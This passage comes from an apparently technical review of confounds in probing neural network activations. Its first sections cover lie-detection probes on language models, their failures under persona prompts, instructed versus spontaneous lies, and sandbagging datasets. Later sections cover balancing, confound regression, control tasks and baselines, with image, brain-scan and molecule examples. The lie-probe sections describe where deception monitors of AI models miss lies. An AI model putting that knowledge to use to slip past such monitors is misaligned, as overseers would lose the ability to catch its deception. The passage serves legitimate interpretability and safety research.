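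The opposite case comes from Gemma 4 31B, where the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 against likelihood, 1.000 against persona belief and 0.990 against compliance. It also scored 1.000 when each answer followed its own prompt, but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues say only that further confounds probably remain to be found.

One possible explanation, which needs no further confound, is that each test reverses one property but a persona prompt reverses all three together. Suppose a probe gives truth a weight of 3 and each property a weight of 2, and count each as +1 or −1, or as 0 where a test leaves it neutral. When one property is reversed and the other two are neutral, a true answer scores 3 − 2 = 1 and a false one −1, so the probe ranks every pair correctly. When all three are reversed, the true answer scores 3 − 6 = −3 and the false one +3, so the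 probe ranks them in the wrong order.

Another explanation is that, after a persona prompt, the model answers the question this probe depends on, "Did you lie?", as the persona. An astronomer who is certain that the Sun circles the Earth, and who has just said the opposite, would have to admit to lying. The test with Nora would not reveal this, because its prompt only describes her private opinion and allows the model to contradict it. The model may treat her belief as information about somebody else, whereas the astronomer's prompt makes the belief the model's own during the conversation.

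The second explanation seems more likely for a score so far below chance, and it is easy to test by checking whether the model's replies to "Did you lie?" change with the persona. If it is right, labeling lies by the persona's beliefs instead of the assistant's would change the AUROC from 0.171 to 0.829. The probe would then be detecting lies, meaning statements that the current speaker believes are false, and would fail only because the researchers label lies from the assistant's point of view. Someone who wants to protect users from misinformation would still have to reject the probe.

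### How far better training takes lie probes

The new probe is good evidence that lie probes are unreliable mostly because of their training examples. Sachin Kumar (not the Kumar of the max-margin proof) makes this argument in general terms in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026). He trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using factual questions that the models answered under instructions to be honest or to lie. On new questions of the same kind, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998. He then had the models answer in eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's, and the average AUROC on the largest model fell to 0.485.

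When Kumar added examples in four of the styles to the training data, the probe for the largest model reached 0.983 on the other four. The added styles account for only part of the improvement over the first experiment, because the second experiment also used layer 34 instead of layer 27. At layer 34, a probe trained without the added styles scored 0.921 on the same four test styles, so the wider range of training styles accounts for an increase of 0.062.

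The added styles also did not remove the main confound. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The original probe separated these from honest answers about as well as it separated actual lies (AUROC 0.998 and 1.000, respectively, on the largest model), so it was evidently detecting the instruction. The deceptive examples contain that instruction in every style, so varying the style cannot teach a probe to ignore it. Kumar thinks the augmented probe may be a more robust detector of the instruction. Putting correct answers and lies under the same prompt, as von Klinski and colleagues did, would expose this confound.

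Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, restrict which parts of the activations the probe can use, without changing the training data. They trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets. It scored 0.706 on reports of insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. They then split the training activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and looked for a few that transferred well. Probes limited to 13 or 14 of these components scored 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on sandbagging.

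The role-play data therefore contained the information needed for a better probe, but ordinary training produced one that relied on other cues. However, the search used labelled examples from the datasets the probe was meant to transfer to. When a language model instead chose the components from descriptions of what each seemed to represent, the scores were 0.881 for insider trading, a useful gain, and 0.662 for sandbagging, which would still miss most of the cases that matter. None of the three datasets separates truth from a suspected confound, so a component that represented compliance, for example, could have appeared transferable.

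*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) examines how to train probes when honest examples are plentiful and dishonest ones rare. With one to ten dishonest examples, using 340 honest examples instead of an equal number raised the AUROC of the paper's best probes by 0.055 on average. Many honest examples can keep a probe from relying on some chance features of the few lies. For example, if the three known lies all happen to be short but half of the honest answers are short too, a probe can't separate them well by length. The extra honest examples don't keep a probe from relying on a property that honest answers rarely have and lies usually do, such as a prompt that pushes the model to lie.

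Tyagi and Heimersheim tested for honesty only on held-out questions from the same benchmark, so their test could not reveal such a property. They also had another language model write extra positive examples for a spam detector. Doubling the number of examples improved the probes, but using ten or twenty times as many made them worse, apparently because the probes learned that model's style.

A lie detector's score also depends on the kind of lie. The DolusChat detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.98 on Llama 3.3 70B, but that figure combines lies the model was instructed to tell with lies it told unprompted. On the instructed lies, the detectors in the study scored between 0.90 and 1.00. On the unprompted ones, the two detectors for the 70B model scored 0.72 and 0.53, and at the cut-off used they flagged about 2%. The paper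 adds that these lies are subtle, so the low scores are not strong evidence of a broken detector. They do show that a high combined score can hide poor performance on the lies a monitor is meant to catch. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trains probes on each kind of lie and tests them on the other, and cites work by Natarajan and colleagues in which different types of deception had partly different representations.

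*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines lies for which wording is an almost perfect confound. In one part of the benchmark Liars' Bench, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they have shown they can answer. In that part, 125 of Llama 3.3 70B's 139 lies are denials of knowledge. A classifier that checked only whether a reply denies knowledge, and used no activations, would reach an AUROC of 0.916.

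To remove this cue, they kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest replies for Llama. They had built several directions from the difference between deceptive and honest role-play. One of these transferred across the benchmark better than ordinary probes on three of four models. On these identical replies, Llama's role-play directions did no better than random directions might.

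A different direction did separate the identical replies on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. To find it, Al Zami and colleagues gave the model questions it could answer and questions nobody could, put the same denial after each, and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. The text of the questions still differed enough between the groups that a classifier given nothing else told them apart 95% of the time. This fell to 86% with a second set of more closely matched questions, and the direction built from that set met all the criteria the researchers had fixed in advance.

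Training on broader data did help on the rest of the benchmark. With the hazardous questions left out, a probe trained on all the other datasets together had an average AUROC of about 0.92 on Llama, as good as the best role-play direction. But a monitor must raise few false alarms. When Al Zami and colleagues set the cut-off to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, all six detectors they compared missed more than half of the lies on every model.

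## Controls built into the examples

Von Klinski and colleagues made their lie probe more reliable by adding examples in which truth and obedience don't coincide. Researchers can address other confounds the same way, by making or finding examples in which the confound no longer indicates the target concept. This is easy with generated images and harder with an existing collection.

### Crossing concept and confound

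Crossing a concept with a confound means including examples of every combination of the two. If each combination has the same number of examples, the set is balanced, and a triangle probe that detects only colour scores 50% on it.

Crossing can address only confounds the researcher has thought of. Devbunova crossed evaluation with prompt format, but the resulting probe could still have relied on the source of each prompt. Even a crossed confound can influence a probe, either because the directions for the concept and the confound overlap or because the clearest examples of the concept happen to share the confounding property.

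Balanced data can also produce misleading scores in cross-validation, which splits the examples into groups called folds and tests each fold with a probe trained on the others. Suppose a set contains two images of each combination and each image forms its own fold. With one red triangle held out, the training set has one red triangle and two red squares, so a probe that reads only colour labels the held-out triangle a square. The same error occurs with every other image, so the probe scores 0% instead of 50%. Folds that each contain one image of every combination avoid the problem.

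Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) warn in *The same analysis approach* that traditional experimental designs can lead to inflated or below-chance accuracies when combined with cross-validation. They recommend running the same analysis on the design variables themselves. Here that means giving the classifier only each image's colour, which would have revealed the 0% accuracy. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* used this approach to check three ways of correcting for confounds, testing in each case whether the confounds still predicted the target and whether the brain data still predicted the confounds.

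### Balancing an existing collection

The original triangle collection has 1,000 images, of which 90% are matching pairs of shape and colour (450 red triangles and 450 blue squares). The rest are 50 blue triangles and 50 red squares. The simplest way to balance the collection is subsampling, which *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) defines as randomly reducing every group to the size of the smallest. That leaves 4 × 50 = 200 images. If 99% of the original images were matching pairs, subsampling would leave only 20.

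The researcher can repeat the random draw and average the results, as in *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions*, a brain-decoding study that repeated its subsampling 100 times. In the triangle collection, however, every draw would include the same 50 blue triangles and 50 red squares, and only the matching images would change.

Reweighting keeps all 1,000 images and counts each mismatched one nine times as heavily in the training loss. But a linear probe with enough weights can classify all 1,000 training images correctly. If training then continues without a penalty on large weights, the reweighting gradually loses its effect, because the probe approaches the max-margin boundary, which is the same however heavily each image counts. In a toy problem in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), reweighting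 worked only if training stopped early enough, whereas subsampling made the model discard the misleading feature. For larger problems, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites one study in which subsampling succeeded and reweighting failed, and another in which the two were competitive on common benchmarks.

Collecting new data avoids both problems but takes more work. Balancing the triangle collection without discarding anything would take 400 more blue triangles and 400 more red squares. They would have to come from the same kind of source as the originals, or the source would become a confound.

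A probe's results can also depend on whether the network was trained on the images used to fit the probe. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) tests a procedure much like probing, which freezes a network and retrains only its last layer on balanced data. One test used Waterbirds, a set of bird images in which the type of bird usually matches the background, land or water. The measure was worst-group accuracy, which *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) defines as the lowest accuracy on any group, here any combination of bird type and background. It was 76.5% when the layer was retrained on the network's own training images and 89.2% when it was retrained on separate validation images. A network may fit its training images so closely that its activations on them are a poor guide to its activations on new images.

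Discarding examples can also distort the test. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted the gender of 217 people from brain scans. Men have larger brains on average. To test whether anything other than size distinguished men's scans from women's, the researchers discarded people until brain size and gender were no longer significantly correlated, which removed 46.1% of the sample in one analysis and 39.6% in another. In many cases performance rose, although it should have fallen.

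Balancing a dataset by discarding examples can raise accuracy by making the test easier. In the simulated dataset with the largest effect out of 1,000, accuracy rose from 59% to 80% because the procedure had mostly removed difficult examples. The classifier got 75% of the discarded examples wrong but only 20% of the remaining ones. Similarly, if blue triangles happen to be clearer than red ones, balancing makes the test easier because it raises the blue share of triangles from 10% to 50%. Reporting accuracy separately for each combination of color and shape would reveal this.

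Snoek and colleagues extend their warning to all counterbalancing, even when researchers plan it before collecting data. That seems too strong for generated image datasets like Trifeature, where researchers don't discard examples and the test isn't meant to estimate accuracy in a natural population.

### Testing where the usual pairing fails

Researchers who can't balance the training data may still be able to balance the test data. Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, train a model on confounded data and test it on a subset in which the target and the confound are independent. They applied this to predicting fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from brain scans of people aged 18 to 88. Fluid intelligence declines with age, and age also affects the scans. In ordinary cross-validation, the average error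 was 4.1 points, compared with a chance level of 6.0, measured by training models on shuffled scores. On the subset, the error was 4.3 and the chance level was 4.6, no longer a significant difference. Most of the apparent success therefore came from age, but this could be seen only from the change in the chance level, because the model's error hardly changed.

Setting aside a balanced test set takes away the mismatched examples that are most needed for training. If the researcher takes 25 images of each combination from the triangle collection, matching pairs rise from 90% of the collection to 94% of the remaining 900 images. Taking 50 of each would leave no mismatched images for training, so nothing in the training data would favour shape over colour.

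The researcher can go further and reverse the correlation, so that most test triangles are blue and most squares red. If a probe's accuracy is p₁ on matching images and p₂ on mismatched ones, then its accuracy on a test set with a share m of matching images is

m·p₁ + (1 − m)·p₂

The least-squares probe that fell from 92% to 63% on a balanced set would score 34% if only one test image in ten matched. By the formula, a reversed test adds no information beyond p₁ and p₂, but it makes reliance on a confound easier to recognise. If the mismatched images were merely hard or unfamiliar, accuracy would fall towards 50%, so a score well below 50% suggests that the probe is following the confound or something correlated with it.

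Another option is to hold out whole combinations, for instance by using blue triangles only for testing. This catches a probe that has in effect learned a list, "red triangle or green triangle or yellow triangle", rather than what triangles have in common. But it also creates a new confound, because no blue object in the training set is a triangle. With k shapes and k colours, and the remaining combinations equally common, the correlation between "blue" and "triangle" becomes −1/k, which is −0.5 for two of each and −0.14 for seven. The probe may therefore fail on blue triangles because of this correlation, especially when there are few shapes and colours.

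The two examples in a matched pair differ only in the target concept. One image might show a red triangle and the other a red square in the same place on the same background. Subtracting one set of activations from the other cancels the effects that shared properties have on both, including properties that nobody has listed. Matched pairs don't control for anything that always changes along with the concept. For example, if the researcher makes every triangle by editing a picture of a square, a probe can succeed by detecting traces of the editing.

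### Subtracting the confound

Confound regression leaves the examples alone and changes their activations. The researcher predicts each activation from the confound and keeps only the remainder:

x_corrected = x − β₀ − β₁c

where c is the confound and the researcher estimates β₀ and β₁ by least squares. With two colours, this amounts to subtracting the average for red images from each red image's activation and the average for blue images from each blue one's.

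The correction can remove part of the target concept as well. Take the earlier model at a correlation of 0.8, in which one activation carries only shape. Nine in ten red images are triangles, so this activation averages 0.8 for red images and −0.8 for blue ones, although colour has no effect on it:

| Image | Shape activation, without noise | After confound regression |
|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | 1 | 0.2 |
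| Blue triangle | 1 | 1.8 |
| Red square | −1 | −1.8 |
| Blue square | −1 | −0.2 |

The matching images are now hard to tell apart. With the same noise as before, the corrected probe is 62% accurate on the original collection, compared with 84% for a probe that reads the uncorrected shape activation. The corrected probe also still responds to colour, and on a balanced set it would label 69% of red images "square".

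In this model, estimating the effect of colour from squares alone would solve the problem, because red and blue squares have the same average shape activation. The method assumes that colour affects triangles and squares in the same way. Taylor and Xu's results cast doubt on that assumption for later layers. Snoek and colleagues mention this variant but did not test it because they think it does not separate the sources of information.

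When Snoek and colleagues applied ordinary confound regression to all their brain scans at once, performance dropped below chance in many analyses. Over the whole dataset, the correction brings each feature's correlation with the target closer to zero than would be expected by chance. A feature that happens to correlate positively with the target in the training folds therefore tends to correlate negatively in the test fold, so the classifier learns the wrong direction. In a simulation with 1,000 features of pure noise and a confound perfectly correlated with the target, accuracy was 0%.

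To fix this, they estimated the correction from the training folds only and applied it unchanged to the test fold. Performance on the brain scans was then lower than without any correction but above chance. They conclude that only this method, of those they tested, controls for confounds properly.

Chyzhyk and colleagues' results suggest that conclusion is too favourable. They predicted the age of 9,302 people from brain scans, with head movement in the scanner as the confound. Even when they estimated the correction on the training data only, the average error was 8.2 years, worse than the 7.1 years for shuffled ages. A model trained on uncorrected data had an average error of 5.1 years on a test set in which age and movement were nearly independent, compared with 7.3 years for shuffled ages. The scans therefore contained information about age apart from movement, and the correction had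 apparently removed too much of it, as in the triangle example.

With a nonlinear probe, confound regression can add information about the confound. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Confound-leakage* with an extreme case, using the target itself as the confound. Regressing it out of a bank's customer data raised a decision tree's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.98, although it should have made prediction harder. The AUROC was also 0.98 when they shuffled the features before the regression to remove any information about the target.

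For example, suppose a feature is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.50 in one group and 0.51 in the other. After the correction, its values are −0.50 and 0.50 in the first group and −0.51 and 0.49 in the second, so the exact value reveals the group. Rectified units pose a similar risk because they output exactly zero for many inputs, and the correction turns those zeros into one number for red images and another for blue ones. Hamdan and colleagues think that linear models probably can't exploit such tiny differences, but that a probe with a hidden layer might. Their shuffling test is a useful check for such probes, though they know of no procedure that definitively rules out leakage.

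Despite these problems, regression is sometimes the only practical choice. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* regressed eight confounds, including luminance, contrast and colour coordinates, out of recordings of brain activity. Crossing eight properties would take 256 combinations even with only two values each.

### Typical colour without visible colour

Researchers can also remove a cue from the input. A greyscale photograph has no hue for a probe to detect, but it may contain other cues to colour, such as the brightness of a white object.

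Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, used this control to study canonical colour, the typical colour of a kind of object, such as yellow for bananas. They collected up to five images for each of 708 object classes and assigned each class one of ten colours, drawing largely on the Wikidata database. They then trained linear probes on the frozen layers of five vision encoders: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2, ViT-MAE and Swin-V2.

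A probe can detect yellow directly in a colour photograph of a banana, so Chen and colleagues converted the images to greyscale and applied histogram equalisation. This spreads each image's brightness values over the whole range, so that a photograph of a pale object is no longer paler overall. They also kept all the images of a class in the same fold, so that each probe was tested only on classes absent from its training data. Otherwise, a probe could have learned to recognise bananas and label them "yellow".

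White was the most common colour, with 99 of the 708 classes, so always answering "white" would give 13.98% accuracy. On the greyscale, equalised images, the best layers of the five encoders reached between 40.2% and 43.8%. Chen and colleagues also compared four sizes of DINOv2:

| Model | Parameters | Colour | Greyscale | Greyscale, equalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 22 million | 71.1% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
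| DINOv2-B | 86 million | 77.0% | 48.6% | 43.8% |
| DINOv2-L | 304 million | 79.4% | 51.0% | 46.0% |
| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 80.6% | 51.8% | 48.0% |

For the largest model, removing hue lowered accuracy by 28.8 percentage points, and equalising brightness lowered it by another 3.8. Equalising can't remove relative brightness, so a white swan is still lighter than the lake around it.

Chen and colleagues checked whether the objects' actual colours could still be detected in the processed images. They used pairs from the Visual-CounterFact dataset, each with an original image and a recoloured version, such as a blue strawberry. After the same processing, a probe for the new colour scored close to its majority baseline on the recoloured images, while probes for the canonical colour scored well above theirs on both versions. The processing seems to have removed most of the information about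 the visible colour, although the check would be weak for brightness cues if the recolouring had changed mainly hue.

The probe was not trained on any bananas, so it must have used something that bananas share with other yellow things. Chen and colleagues describe this as object-level information from which the typical colour follows. For example, if an encoder represents an object as a leafy plant, a probe can predict "green" for a species that was not in its training data. They also trained a second probe to predict the object's class. In roughly 55–65% of cases in the later layers of four encoders, the colour probe predicted the typical colour of the class that the second probe predicted. This figure includes cases where the predicted class was wrong.

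But the colour probe doesn't seem to depend on the exact class. One of the CLIP encoders was trained further as part of mPLUG-Owl, a model that answers questions about images. This reduced the class probe's accuracy from 64.4% to 7.0%, but the colour probe's only from 43.0% to 30.8%. Both accuracies recovered substantially when Chen and colleagues probed later parts of mPLUG-Owl, so the encoder probably still held the information in a different form.

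The study has no untrained baseline, so the 48.0% doesn't show how much the encoder learned about typical colours. Texture was decodable above chance even in Hermann and Lampinen's random networks, and leafy textures alone would suggest green. Holding out a class also leaves similar classes in the training set, so a probe trained on lemons may get a grapefruit right because the two look alike in greyscale.

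### When a cue counts as a confound

Object identity is a confound when testing whether an encoder represents the colour visible in an image, because a probe could predict "yellow" from features that identify a banana. Full-colour images of blue strawberries would expose such a probe. When testing whether an encoder represents an object's typical colour, the visible colour is the confound and greyscale images are the right control. Chen and colleagues don't treat identity as a confound, because an object's typical colour depends on what kind of thing it is.

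Snoek and colleagues write that "one researcher's signal is another researcher's confound". Chyzhyk and colleagues also hold that the research question, not the data, determines what is a confound. They give the example of patients who move more in a brain scanner than healthy people. A diagnostic tool may reasonably use this movement, since future patients will probably move too. But if one hospital recruited more of the patients, a tool that relied on recognising that hospital's scanner would fail elsewhere. A researcher who wants to know how the disease affects the brain would have to exclude both the movement and the scanner differences.

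### Concepts that can't be crossed and confounds nobody has listed

A stronger claim would be that an encoder represents typical colour in addition to the kind of object. No dataset can test this by pairing one kind of object with different typical colours, because all bananas, for example, have the same typical colour.

Shape has a similar problem with size. An equilateral triangle has a perimeter about 14% longer than that of a square with the same area. If their perimeters are equal, their areas differ. One solution is to use both kinds of pair, so that neither area nor perimeter alone predicts the shape in every pair. A probe could still compute the squared perimeter divided by the area, which is 20.8 for any equilateral triangle and 16 for any square. But this ratio doesn't depend on size, and it's debatable whether it is a confound or part of the difference between the shapes.

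Crossing and regression do not help with a confound that nobody has recorded. Chyzhyk and colleagues leave this problem for future research because statistical methods can do little about it. Matched pairs help if the confound is the same in both examples. Testing on a dataset from a different source helps if the confound is not correlated with the concept there.

Researchers can also create a confound by filtering a balanced set. Suppose the set has 100 images of each combination of color and shape, and the network misclassifies half of the blue squares and nothing else. If the researcher keeps only the correctly classified images, two thirds of the remaining squares are red, compared with half of the triangles. Chyzhyk and colleagues describe this as collider bias, in which selecting examples by a consequence of two properties can make those properties correlated. Lie datasets can have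 the same problem when researchers keep only the cases in which the model obeyed an instruction to lie, because the model may obey more readily on some topics than on others.

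## Checks on the probe itself

Researchers can't always change the data. Someone else may have collected the examples, or nobody may suspect a confound until the probe has scored well. Researchers can still retrain the probe on other labels or inputs and compare the scores, or examine the direction it learned.

### Memorising words

A part-of-speech probe can score well without detecting parts of speech. "The" is always a determiner, so a probe that recognises this word in the activations only has to remember the right tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far probes can get in this way. For their control task, they gave every distinct word a random label from the same 45 part-of-speech tags. "Dog" might get the tag for prepositions, and it would keep that tag in every sentence. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so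 a probe can predict them in new sentences only by recognising each word and remembering its label. They define selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They applied this to the first contextual layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
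| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points of accuracy on part-of-speech tagging but more than 21 points on the random labels. The gain on tagging may therefore come from the probe rather than from ELMo. Even the linear probe memorises many of the random labels.

The more powerful probe also often mistakenly tagged names that end in -s, such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural names. Hewitt and Liang suspect that its hidden layer combined two cues, one for names and one for plural endings, into a category of its own.

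*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best model just memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its part-of-speech score. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels. Each label depends only on the word, so activations that identify the word contain everything a probe needs to learn the labels. Selectivity therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe.

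*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help, including the bits for the probe itself. Memorising a long list of words increases this total, but a confound that is easy to read reduces it, just as the target concept would.

### Why random labels miss a confound

A probe can have high selectivity without detecting the target property, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes that property. Their own example of word frequency shows why. Suppose one probe distinguishes nouns from verbs only by how common a word is, and is right 80% of the time. Another detects the part of speech itself but is wrong on 20% of the words. If neither can memorise, both score 50% on random labels, which are unrelated to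 either frequency or grammar, so both have a selectivity of 30 points.

A control task can catch a confound only if its labels preserve the confound's link with the real labels. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used such a control in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They copied activations from a language model's written-out reasoning into a run where the model had to answer at once, then trained probes to predict from those activations whether the answer would be correct. A probe might succeed just by detecting how far the reasoning had progressed, so they shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. A probe that detects only position should do equally well on real and shuffled labels. On average, their probes scored 0.284 higher on the real labels for one model and 0.263 higher for the other, so they must have detected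 more than position.

For the triangle collection, the equivalent is to shuffle the labels within the red images and within the blue images. Colour still matches the label 90% of the time, but shape no longer gives any information about the label beyond colour. A probe that uses only colour scores 90% either way. The earlier least-squares probe, trained at a correlation of 0.8, scores 92% on the real labels, only about two points higher than on the shuffled ones.

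### The same probe on an untrained network

Whereas control tasks change the labels, an untrained baseline keeps them and takes the activations from the same network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this comparison should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of tests, found spots in the brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs.

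The paper reports a test on BERT, a language model, with random weights. Using the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews, a probe predicted better than chance whether each sentence was positive or negative. This can happen because different words still produce different activations when the weights are random. The paper also suggests intermediate baselines, such as a partly trained network or one with only a single block randomised. These can help locate the training stage or the layer at which a property becomes easier to decode.

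In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) ran several checks on linear probes of SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules by choosing chemical reactions step by step. The probes used the network's activations for 32,054 molecules to predict eleven properties, including size, polarity and an index of how much a molecule resembles a drug. For the drug index, the probe's predictions explained 0.586 of the variance, compared with 0.581 for the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. Training the network raised the explained variance by at most 0.036 for any property, and for molecular size the probe did slightly better on the untrained network.

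The trained network designs useful molecules and the untrained one can't, so training taught the network something that these probes don't detect. A S and colleagues used only one random initialisation, so they don't know how much the baseline varies, but testing more initialisations is unlikely to make a gain of 0.005 important.

They also shuffled the labels among the molecules, and the AUROC of their yes-or-no probes fell to 0.49–0.52. They take this as evidence against memorising, but it is weaker evidence than a control task gives. Each molecule has its own random label, so even a probe that had memorised every training molecule couldn't predict the label of a new one. Shuffling is better at exposing faults in the test, such as duplicates that have the same label in both the training and test data.

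A small gain over an untrained network can also hide a change in how the probe succeeds. Hewitt and Liang compared two layers of ELMo with an untrained network that took the same word embeddings as input:

| Activations | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

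A probe on ELMo's second layer is hardly more accurate than one on the untrained network. But individual words are harder to recognise in the second layer, so the probe is less able to memorise a label for each word. Since it does as well anyway, Hewitt and Liang conclude that it must rely on something the network learned.

Comparing a probe's scores on trained and untrained networks doesn't show whether it reads the concept or a confound. Colour was perfectly decodable from some untrained layers in the Trifeature experiments, so a triangle probe that reads colour could score 90% both before and after training. The comparison would correctly show that training didn't raise the score, but it wouldn't show that the probe ignores triangles. If training made the confound easier to read, the score would rise, and a researcher might take this as evidence that the network had learned the concept.

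### The raw input and the confound alone

Another baseline gives the probe the input itself, such as the pixel values of an image. For molecules, A S and colleagues used simple counts, such as the number of rings, and a standard list of the small fragments that each molecule contains. This baseline scored 0.612 on the drug index, slightly better than SynFlowNet's activations.

The order reversed when A S and colleagues split the data so that no test molecule shared its core structure with a training molecule. The input baseline fell to 0.568, while the activations' score barely changed. The fragment lists had apparently helped the probe recognise close relatives of the training molecules. An input baseline can therefore look too strong when the test examples closely resemble the training examples. Beating the baseline also doesn't show that training helped, since an untrained network rearranges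 the input too. A S and colleagues did not test their untrained network on the harder split.

A confound-only baseline is a classifier that receives only the suspected confound. In one test in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a probe for moral content in language models has to beat such a baseline, a classifier based on weighted word counts, by at least 10 percentage points. Al Zami and colleagues' check for denials of knowledge served the same purpose for lie probes and reached an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

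The comparison shows how well a probe could do with the confound alone. It doesn't show what the probe actually uses, as the earlier model of shape and colour makes clear:

| Probe | Accuracy on its test collection | Colour-only baseline | Shape accuracy on mismatched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at a correlation of 0.8 | 92% | 90% | 27% |
| Trained at a correlation of 0.5 | 87% | 75% | 66% |
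| Trained on balanced data, tested at 0.8 | 84% | 90% | 84% |

A rule that requires a probe to beat its baseline by 10 points would keep the second probe and reject the third. The second passes with a 12-point lead although it still relies partly on colour, while the third falls 6 points short and ignores colour completely.

### What the activations add

Subtracting a baseline's score has another weakness. Suppose that 90% of the words in a text can only be nouns or only be verbs, and that 10% can be either. A baseline that uses the word but not its context gets the first group right and guesses on the second, for an accuracy of 95%. Suppose also that a layer's activations distinguish nouns from verbs only for the ambiguous words. A probe on this layer must guess on the rest, so it scores 55%, 40 points below the baseline, even though the layer contains exactly the information the baseline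 lacks.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline to both probes. If B is the baseline, φ(X) the activations and Perf the performance of a trained probe, ordinary subtraction computes

Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B)

and conditional probing computes

Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

The square brackets mean that the probe receives both lists of numbers, one after the other. In the second term, zeros replace the activations. For the ambiguous words, the layer adds 100% − 95% = 5 points.

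Hewitt and colleagues measure the probe's performance by its average log loss, in bits, instead of its accuracy. The difference then estimates how much uncertainty about the label a probe of the chosen type, such as a linear one, can remove by using the activations in addition to the baseline.

With word embeddings as the baseline, conditional probing halved the gap between the two ELMo layers in information about coarse parts of speech. Ordinary subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. In RoBERTa, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word embeddings faded, while the part that came from context persisted into deeper layers.

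The same method can use a confound as the baseline. In the triangle collection, colour alone gives 90% accuracy. Adding the earlier model's two activations raises accuracy by 3 points, to 93%. On a balanced set, the activations would add 34 points, because colour would not predict shape. A small conditional score therefore does not necessarily mean that the layer represents shape poorly.

Supplying the colour label also changes what the probe learns. The probe no longer needs the colour activation, so its weight on that activation falls to zero and it relies entirely on the shape activation. The researcher could then drop the colour label and keep a triangle probe that doesn't respond to colour, but only because shape and colour have separate activations in this example. In the second version of the model, where the shape and colour directions are 60 degrees apart, the probe uses the supplied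 label to cancel the effect of colour. Without the label, it gets shape right only 65% of the time on a balanced set.

Conditional probing also depends on a complete description of the confound. If the baseline records only "red" or "blue" but darker reds are more common among triangles, activations that encode shade will improve on the baseline even if they don't encode shape.

### Probes that never saw the concept

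The checks so far compare scores. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried to build probes that succeed for the wrong reason and then measured how closely ordinary probes resemble them. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, from Broden, a collection of images with outlines of the objects in them. For each concept, they proceeded as follows:

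1. They trained an ordinary linear probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it.
2. They ran this probe on other images without the object until they had 50 that it wrongly classified as containing it.
3. They trained a second probe to separate these 50 false positives from the original 50 negative images.
4. They tested both probes on the same 100 new images with the object and 100 without it.

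For the concept "car", the second probe therefore learned from 100 images without cars. Across all concepts, these false-positive probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for chance. The mean cosine similarity between each concept's two vectors was 0.62, while the ordinary vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

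Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the ordinary probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations. Their images support this for some concepts. Many false positives for "car" showed roads and buildings. Images generated to strongly activate the ordinary "car" vector contained roads and plants, which were much less prominent after the researchers subtracted the part of the vector that it shared with the false-positive vector. The "building" probe often responded to the upper corners of an image, perhaps as a sign of sky.

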